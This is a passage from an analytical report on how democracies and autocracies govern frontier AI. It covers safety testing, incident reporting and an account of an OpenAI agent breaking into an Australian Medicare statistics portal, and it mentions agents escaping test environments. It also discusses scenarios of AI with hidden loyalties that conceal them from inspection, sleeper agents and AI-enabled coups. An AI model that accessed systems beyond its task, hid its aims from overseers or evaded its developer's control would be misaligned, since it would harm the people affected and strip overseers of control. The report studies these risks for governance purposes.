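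An order that President Biden signed in 2023 required American developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. State laws cover part of the gap. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Britain has no such law and depends on what companies agree to tell it.

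In China, before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must file the service with the internet regulator. The rule exempts systems that a company uses only for its own research. This is a serious gap, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that the public couldn't use.

### Testing models

Britain has the best government testers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. AISI's annual funding was about £66 million in 2025, and the government has since promised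 another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

AISI tests the most powerful models before release, but no law requires companies to submit them, so it has to stay on good terms with their developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes this position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder.

CAISI, the American body that ran the hijacking tests on Chinese models, also depends on voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. The United States spends far less than Britain on testing frontier models, even though it builds them and Britain does not. CAISI is much smaller than AISI, with about $10 million from Congress in the 2026 budget year. The extra £120 million for AISI (roughly $160 million) is about 16 times as much, but it may be spread over several years.

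The EU's AI Office can order an evaluation of a model and demand access to it, including its source code. But it had only about 125 staff in 2025, who also had to promote European AI and write guidance for the rest of the AI Act. The Commission sought outside contractors for about €9 million of safety testing that year. Even with more money, the office would struggle to hire people who can run these tests, because they can earn far more at AI companies.

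### What China tests for

China's compulsory tests mostly concern a model's output. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 document that lists 31 risks in five groups and later became the basis of a national standard. Eight of the risks are violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to subvert state power and damaging the country's image, but also pornography and the promotion of terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest concern commercial wrongs, individual rights and accuracy in sensitive services.

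The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with making a biological weapon. The document only advised developers to pay attention to such dangers in the longer term.

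China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which official cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, goes further by covering loss of control, misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the spread of flaws from an open-weight model to products built on it. But the framework is guidance, so a company can file a service without testing for any of these risks.

Some Chinese institutions test for catastrophic risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders present as China's counterpart to AISI. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Several members have tested whether models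 could help users make dangerous chemicals and whether they produce answers that harm China's national image. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

As of mid-2025, CnAISDA itself tested no models. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably supported it mostly to take part in international discussions. The network structure lets the party listen to several groups of experts without giving any of them authority over developers. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so this structure isn't unique to autocracies.

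China therefore has a working system for inspecting models before release, and its reach may exceed what elected governments have. The regulator could fairly easily add questions about pathogens or deception to the compulsory tests. Testing whether an agent evades its developer's control would be harder, because its answers to 1,000 questions wouldn't reveal much about what it does over several days with access to a computer.

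### Preventing theft and stopping a model

American developers hold most of the model weights that others would want to steal. The United States has powerful intelligence agencies and can prosecute spies, but it mostly leaves companies to secure their own systems. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. He had copied confidential files for about a year before Google found out. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models, but the AI Office has little experience defending against foreign intelligence services. Chinese companies publish some of their weights, and outsiders know little about how well they guard the rest.

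China can stop a public AI service most easily. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store in August 2023 because they lacked the licences that new rules required. The EU can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has had these powers for only a few months, but national regulators in Europe have already blocked services under privacy law, as Italy did with DeepSeek's app in January 2025.

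Withdrawing a model from Europe wouldn't stop an American company from training or using it in California. No American agency has clear legal authority to halt a dangerous training run, although a president could try to use emergency powers. Britain is in a similar position. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after this year's incidents were the companies' own decisions.

### Responding to an incident

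Britain's October budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents escape their developers' control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two earlier pilots used AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. In the United States, by contrast, the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

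Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. Since November 2025, Chinese companies have had four hours to report a serious cyber incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. The EU's code of practice for AI developers allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or one day if lives are in danger. It counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so an agent that broke into a foreign government's website without hurting anyone would probably not qualify.

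### The Medicare intrusion in Australia

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Australia is a rich democracy with a capable civil service, its own AI safety institute and a strong signals intelligence agency, so the case shows that even a well-administered state can miss such an intrusion.

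Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, after searching billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

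The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion about 92 days after it happened: OpenAI took 54 days to record it and another 29 to tell Australia, and the report then took nine days to reach the office from elsewhere in the government. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of recording the incident, the total would have been about 66 days. A reporting deadline starts only once someone detects an intrusion, and the government's own systems never detected this one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered investigators to find out why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

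The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was an old system, separate from Medicare's main one. But nobody in Australia knew about the access for nearly three months, so an agent trying to do damage would have had that long to do it.

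OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of its models' activity, prompted by its July attack on Hugging Face. Australia therefore learned of its own incident because of an unrelated one that had become public in the United States. A Chinese developer in the same position might have told the Chinese government within hours, but Australia would have depended on that government to pass on the warning.

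Democratic scrutiny worked better than detection. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, five days after his office learned of it, and a senator's request later led to the release of almost 100 pages of correspondence. Scrutiny still had limits. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the government released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review but not its findings.

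The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for a regulator that can evaluate models and penalise companies, and for a possible crime of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The review recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting duty, which is weaker than the headlines suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome such a duty, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Legislation should follow in 2027.

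OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment. The Australian police hadn't opened an investigation by November, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against breaking into computers. Those laws usually require proof that a person meant to break in, which is hard to get when an AI agent did it on its own.

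### A voluntary accord and binding audits

The main American response in the autumn of 2026 was the White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is legally unenforceable, so a company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure but wouldn't have to pay a fine or withdraw a model.

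Illinois legally requires frontier developers to undergo safety audits. Making audits mandatory rather than voluntary matters most when they are inconvenient. Four of the largest American developers have already weakened their pledges to pause, partly because of competition, and the same pressure could lead them to weaken voluntary audits. A company can't opt out of a law this way, and its rivals must comply too.

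A binding rule may still be ineffective if the penalty is small. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. Audit laws also depend on the auditors, and a state with nobody who can judge their work must trust specialists whom the developers may be paying, much as the Federal Aviation Administration trusted Boeing's employees to help certify the 737 MAX. Illinois could solve part of this problem by using the expertise of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but CAISI is small and answers to an administration that prefers voluntary rules.

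### Expertise in weakly governed states

Few governments outside the richest countries can test a frontier model. An international network of AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members. Kenya was the only one from Africa, and none came from Latin America. Advanced economies averaged about 0.68 and low-income countries about 0.32 on the International Monetary Fund's 2024 index of AI readiness, which runs from 0 to 1. The index covers general conditions such as internet access, education and legal institutions, so it probably understates the gap in specialist expertise.

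The ability to respond to a cyberattack is more widespread. The International Telecommunication Union found in 2024 that 139 of 194 countries had a working national computer emergency team, up from 109 three years earlier. These teams vary greatly in quality.

Even better-prepared countries have few arrangements specifically for AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The conference is based in Beijing, and a mostly Chinese team wrote the report, which states that it does not rank countries. Because the assessment relies on public information, it can't distinguish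 a working reporting system from one that exists mainly on paper, and it would have missed the problems that appeared when somebody used Australia's tip-off mailbox.

### Will weakly governed states host unsafe AI development?

Frontier AI developers would find it harder than shipping companies to escape oversight by moving to a country with no capable regulator. A shipowner can register a vessel in Liberia without moving anything there, but a frontier developer needs a large data centre with reliable power. Liberia's main hydroelectric plant has a capacity of 88 megawatts, less than half of the 200-megawatt first phase of the data centre that OpenAI will use in Abu Dhabi. Investors also want courts that will protect their property.

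The American government's choice of targets fits this argument. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. These five countries have functioning power grids and administrations. If developers do look for lax rules abroad, they will probably choose capable states that decline to regulate.

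Misuse of AI is more likely to be based in weakly governed places. For years, armed groups and corrupt officials in Myanmar's borderlands have protected compounds where criminals run online fraud, much of it with forced labour. Such criminals can download open weights or rent access to a model instead of training one, and no police force is likely to shut them down.

### Are they the likeliest victims?

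Rich countries are probably more likely targets of runaway AI agents than weak states are, because an agent's tasks determine which systems it accesses, and rich countries have more websites, data and companies that use AI. Australia's government was the first known to have its website broken into by an AI agent.

But weak states would suffer more from each attack. In November 2022, a cyberattack took much of Vanuatu's government offline for weeks, and officials used pen and paper until Australian specialists helped restore the systems. A hypothetical example shows why the number of attacks is a poor measure of the harm they do. Suppose a capable state faces 100 attacks a year and 2% succeed, while a weak state faces 20 and 15% succeed. If each successful attack disrupts services for one day in the capable state and 30 days in the weak one, the capable state loses two days a year and the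 weak state loses 90.

AI may widen this difference by shortening the time available to fix software. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now take about ten hours. Services Australia took more than three times that long to see OpenAI's email. Burke's figures are hard to verify, but even a much smaller change would hurt governments with few technical staff.

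Weak states are also less likely to notice that an agent has broken in, which adds to reporting bias.

### Does lack of computing power keep them marginal?

A lack of chips keeps weak states out of frontier development. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies operated most of those centres. A country without these facilities would not become a leading developer just by relaxing its regulations.

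Using a model takes far less computing power than training one, and a model's misuse can harm a country that has never had an AI data centre. Somebody could release an AI-designed pathogen there, and the epidemic might spread widely before an understaffed health ministry identified it. A government that depends on a foreign model for its tax or benefit system would also have little influence over a company that changed or withdrew the model.

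Weak states therefore play little part in building frontier AI, but harm from it can still occur there. Training more of their incident responders and laboratory staff would also help against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics, so it would be worth paying for even if the risk from AI turned out to be small. Foreign help can replace some missing capacity, as it did in Vanuatu, but not if the potential helpers are dealing with the same emergency at home.

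### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over frontier AI, have begun to discuss its risks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

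On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would follow a warning.

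Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military action autonomously. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither side has therefore defined a "major" action or said how the other could check compliance. It is unclear whether the promised exchange on AI took place separately from the summit.

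The new American chip rule came out three days before the leaders met, and China threatened countermeasures. The dispute makes detailed technical exchanges harder, because each side will suspect the other of using talks about testing to learn what its rival's models can do. It need not end the dialogue, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline through much worse disputes.

Governments can use an alert channel to share only the incidents they know about and are willing to disclose. The United States has no general federal rule requiring developers to report a loss of control, so an American company could discover one weeks before the White House did. OpenAI, for example, discovered the Medicare intrusion weeks before it told the Australian government. The Chinese government can demand reports within hours, but its record on SARS gives the US government reason to doubt that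 it would quickly pass on an embarrassing one.

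## Scenarios in which AI is used to seize or keep power

Regime type could affect AI risk, and AI could also affect regime type. A leader could use AI to seize power and turn a democracy into an autocracy, or a ruler could use it to stay in power and make an autocracy permanent.

Nobody is known to have staged a coup with AI, so the coup scenarios are arguments about future systems. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes these scenarios as convincing but notes that they rest on little empirical work. The evidence on surveillance is better, because police forces and armies already use AI to track people and choose targets.

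Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed scenarios. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It says an AI-enabled coup could happen in a democracy or an autocracy, but it doesn't rank regimes by how exposed they are, so any ranking has to be inferred from what restrains leaders in each kind of regime.

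### AI that obeys one leader

Even a dictator depends on people who could refuse him. Soldiers can decline to shoot, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, his winning coalition (selectorate theory's term for the supporters a leader needs to stay in power) could shrink to almost nobody.

AI could be used to seize power without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under military pressure buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. The robots later carry out an illegal order. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

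Autocracies are probably the most exposed, because no court or legislature can stop the ruler from ordering obedient military AI. Its main effect there would be to keep him in power. Milan Svolik, a political scientist, found that regime insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Obedient military AI would protect a ruler from these insiders. Democracies have more to lose, since their constitutions rely on officers refusing illegal orders, but their legislatures could require military AI to refuse such orders too. A weak state couldn't build a robot army, although its ruler might import one.

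AI could also change an autocracy long before robots replace soldiers. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) notes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees China's AI sector. Companies that owe their success to Xi could become a new base of support, which would let him rely less on the established party elite and move China closer to a personalist regime. Kaire accepts that nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

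### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks a senior executive at an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Today the executive would need engineers to train the hidden loyalty into a model, and one of them might object or tell the press. If AI did the research instead, the executive could order it to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty to the next. The army might eventually buy one of these later models, and an inspection at that point could miss the loyalty because the model would be trying to hide it.

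Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a particular trigger appears. But Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model undetected would be very difficult today.

A government's exposure to hidden loyalties in AI systems depends more on its technical capacity than on its regime type. A government that can't examine a model's weights and training data has to trust the supplier, so weak states that buy foreign systems are the most exposed. An autocrat can force a domestic developer to open its records, but he also needs inspectors who understand them and dare to report what they find. Buying from several independent developers would help any government, because one compromised supplier would then control only part of its forces.

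### Exclusive access to the best AI

A small group might also seize power if it alone had the most capable AI. The group could hack many military systems at once, or design and build weapons in automated factories without workers who might expose the plan. It could also work through legal channels, using the AI to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and justify emergency powers. Opponents can normally prevent this because they have comparable lawyers, strategists and engineers, but they would lose that parity without comparable AI.

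The country most at risk is the one that hosts the leading developer, currently the United States. Company executives could demand unrestricted access to the developer's models to raise their productivity, and a president could demand it on national security grounds. A company can refuse the president, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but refusing would be much harder for a government project.

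Forethought therefore advises governments not to merge frontier development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Such a project could reduce racing and protect model weights better. Sharing access more widely also has benefits and risks. Publishing a model that is excellent at hacking would end anyone's monopoly on it, but it would also let criminals use it. As a compromise, Forethought proposes giving the most dangerous capabilities to several trusted bodies, including auditors and legislators from all major parties, and logging how they use them. This would work much less well in an autocracy, where all those bodies may answer to the ruler.

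### Would developing countries come first?

According to one 2026 argument, the first AI-enabled seizures of power will happen in developing countries that use frontier models but don't build them. Developers design their safeguards mainly around the laws and politics of their own country. A company might refuse to help with a coup in Washington but pay little attention to one abroad, or even assist it in return for minerals or market access. Methods that worked could then spread to richer countries.

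Foreign companies have taken sides in domestic power struggles before. In the 1950s the United Fruit Company lobbied the US government against Guatemala's elected government, which the CIA helped to overthrow in 1954. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. But neither case involved advanced AI, and neither shows that AI would be used to seize or keep power in developing countries before rich ones.

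Dependence on a foreign model can also restrain a ruler, since the supplier can see what he is doing and cut him off. Open weights remove this restraint. Coups are more common in poor countries even without AI. Soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023 with ordinary weapons. If the first coup involving AI happens in a country like these, that may only reflect where coups usually happen.

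### Could AI make an autocracy last?

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) treats permanent totalitarian rule as a possible global catastrophe. Caplan asked whether the worst dictatorships ended because of an inherent weakness or by luck. In *What the Future Holds*, a post with excerpts from the chapter, he notes that Hitler's regime ended in military defeat, while Soviet and Chinese rule became milder after Stalin and Mao died.

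Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it solves the problem of succession. Future leaders who learn how people live in freer countries may lose faith in the system. The regime could isolate them, but it would then fall behind its rivals. North Korea fits this argument fairly well. It has passed power from father to son twice while keeping out most foreign influence, and it is far poorer than South Korea. Caplan therefore most feared political movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country as an example, and technology that solves the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists these technologies as better surveillance, engineering of citizens' behaviour and longer lives for rulers.

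AI might solve the succession problem without keeping the ruler alive. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could preserve almost any set of aims for millions of years. Their argument has several steps:

- **Storage:** A written constitution leaves room for interpretation, but a stored AI mind could judge new situations as its makers would have wanted. Digital error correction would keep the copy exact.
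- **Staff:** AI systems would do all the work the institution needs, so it wouldn't depend on humans with ambitions or doubts of their own.
- **Drift:** Systems that learn from experience might change their aims. The institution could consult a fresh copy of the original on important decisions, or have many copies vote.
- **Defence:** If the institution had uncontested military and economic power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a serious challenge.

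Voting among copies would work very well against random drift. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, a majority of three copies would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of eleven would be wrong only 0.03% of the time. Voting would not correct a flaw that every copy shared, such as a mistake in the original training.

Together, these steps would resolve Caplan's dilemma. AI successors wouldn't lose faith after seeing a freer country, so the regime could study its rivals without isolating anyone.

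However, *AGI and Lock-in* covers what would be feasible, not what is likely. It assumes that developers learn to make AI reliably pursue chosen aims, which they can't yet do. Its claim about millions of years also requires an institution that dominates the world, because an autocrat with foreign rivals might preserve his aims perfectly and still lose a war. The same methods could preserve a democracy, although voters who wanted to keep the right to change their minds would have to lock in little else.

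### The autocrat's calibration problem

Even with better record-keeping, surveillance software needs a cut-off score above which it flags a citizen as dangerous. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that every cut-off harms the regime, because a low one flags many innocent people, who may become enemies, and a high one misses real opponents.

Because active opponents are rare, even accurate software for detecting them can flag mostly innocent people. If one citizen in 10,000 is a threat, a population of one million includes 100 threats. Software that is 99% accurate would catch 99 of them but would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 100 flagged people would be a real threat.

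An invented example shows how the cut-off matters. Suppose again that a population of a million people includes 100 opponents. Ordinary people's risk scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Opponents' scores have the same spread but a mean of 3, or 5 if the software is better at telling the groups apart.

| Cut-off score | Innocent people flagged | Opponents missed | Opponents missed by better software |
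|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,700 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 50 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 84 | 16 |

Better AI could greatly reduce the tradeoff between missing opponents and flagging innocent people, though Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that it can't eliminate it. To miss only 16 opponents, the weaker software has to flag 22,700 innocent people, while the better software has to flag 32. AI agents could also investigate each flagged person, a job that now overwhelms human analysts.

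A better reason to doubt that rulers can predict dissent is that people adapt. They wear masks, leave their phones at home and invent new slang, so software trained on their past behaviour becomes less accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying someone the police already suspect, but doubt that it can pick out future opponents among millions of people with no record.

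Their main Chinese example is the COVID health code, which rated people green, yellow or red. They think the code's arbitrary restrictions fed the protests of November 2022, after which the government abruptly loosened its controls. They call this cycle "threshold whiplash". But people were protesting against lockdowns in general, so this is weak evidence about predictive software. Beraja and colleagues found that police AI weakened protest in Chinese prefectures, which suggests that imperfect systems can still help a ruler.

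Iran is a clearer case of AI failing to prevent dissent. The government installed cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. So the calibration problem can make a regime less secure without making its citizens any safer. The problem would also matter less to a ruler who could put down a revolt with obedient robots instead of relying on soldiers to fire.

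### Distorted information

AI might also mislead the ruler who relies on it, in a version of the dictator's dilemma. Local officials have reason to suppress alerts when the leadership wants stability and to invent threats when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software exaggerate its accuracy, and frightened citizens hide what they think. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that software trained on such data makes the data look more authoritative without making it more accurate.

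Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a similar argument in "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay. Elections and open debate give democratic governments some chance to discover their mistakes. Machine learning can reinforce the assumptions of an autocrat who hopes it will replace this feedback. If police search a district because software flagged it, they will record more offences there, and the software will treat those records as confirmation. Farrell and his co-authors think this could make dictators more dangerous to other countries, since a deluded ruler may take risks that a well-informed one would avoid. They also expect AI to harm democracies by worsening polarisation.

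How much AI distorts a ruler's information probably depends on where that information comes from. Luis Martínez, an economist, compared countries' reported growth with the growth in night-time light in satellite images, and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. A ruler could use such images to catch officials who lie about factories or harvests, but they can't show whether people are loyal. Accurate information also doesn't help a ruler who ignores it.

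### Could AI threaten the autocrat?

A ruler who uses AI to run his government may lose control of the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that autonomous AI is escaping the control of authoritarian and democratic states alike. Law works by setting rules for people and punishing those who break them. An AI agent isn't a legal person and doesn't fear punishment, so in Veitch's view the law can't control it. As governments build AI into their basic functions, they come to depend on systems they can't hold to account.

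Veitch's argument is philosophical, and he supports the claim about autocracies mainly with analogies. He writes that even the strongest state can't keep out pollution or a financial crash. But AI runs on computers that somebody owns, so an autocrat can punish the owners or cut off their electricity, as long as he can find the machines and doesn't need them to run his own government.

Forethought describes how an AI system with hidden aims of its own might help a leader take power and later remove him. Nobody has observed this, but OpenAI's agents have escaped their test environments, and OpenAI has far more expertise than most governments. Even a selfish ruler would therefore want to prevent a loss of control, if his advisers dared to tell him that the AI systems protecting him were unsafe.

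### Systems already in use

Many governments already have AI systems that could support authoritarian control. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six such systems, mostly using sources they collected in July and August 2025. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use. They looked for features that help a government coerce people, avoid accountability, control information, punish people in advance or exclude minorities, and for safeguards that exist only on paper.

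| System | Country and V-Dem class in the study | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, liberal democracy | Reading licence plates | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Finding suspects in public | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Cancelled |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Reportedly no longer in use |
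| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, closed autocracy | Policing Xinjiang | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Facial recognition in the Moscow metro | Expanding |

The American classification is out of date, since V-Dem rated the country an electoral democracy for 2025.

Sania and colleagues expected the features to differ significantly between regimes but found no clear pattern. Weak safeguards, for example, appeared in several democracies. American police have to record why they search Flock Safety's data, but investigations found that they often enter vague reasons. The Israeli army said that analysts checked Lavender's targets against international law, while journalists reported that some spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. Data collected for one purpose was also used for another. By 2022, Russian police had used the metro's system to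 detain 141 people for protesting.

The surveillance systems didn't need advanced AI to do harm. In Xinjiang, cameras use sophisticated image recognition, but the system for choosing whom the police should detain applies simple rules, which count practices such as donating to a mosque as suspicious.

This comparison is good evidence that democracies can build the tools of authoritarian control, but much weaker evidence that regime type makes little difference to how governments use them. Sania and colleagues recorded which features each system had, not how much harm it did, so an Amsterdam welfare pilot and a system for mass detention can share a feature. They also left features that prevent abuse for later research, although democracies should differ most from autocracies in those features. Six systems, studied through English-language sources, are also too few to isolate the effect of regime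 type.

Outside evaluators tested the Dutch and British systems, but there was less information about oversight of the Chinese, Russian and Israeli ones. Amsterdam was the only government to formally dismantle its system, after tests found that the software was biased against some applicants and did worse than the existing process.
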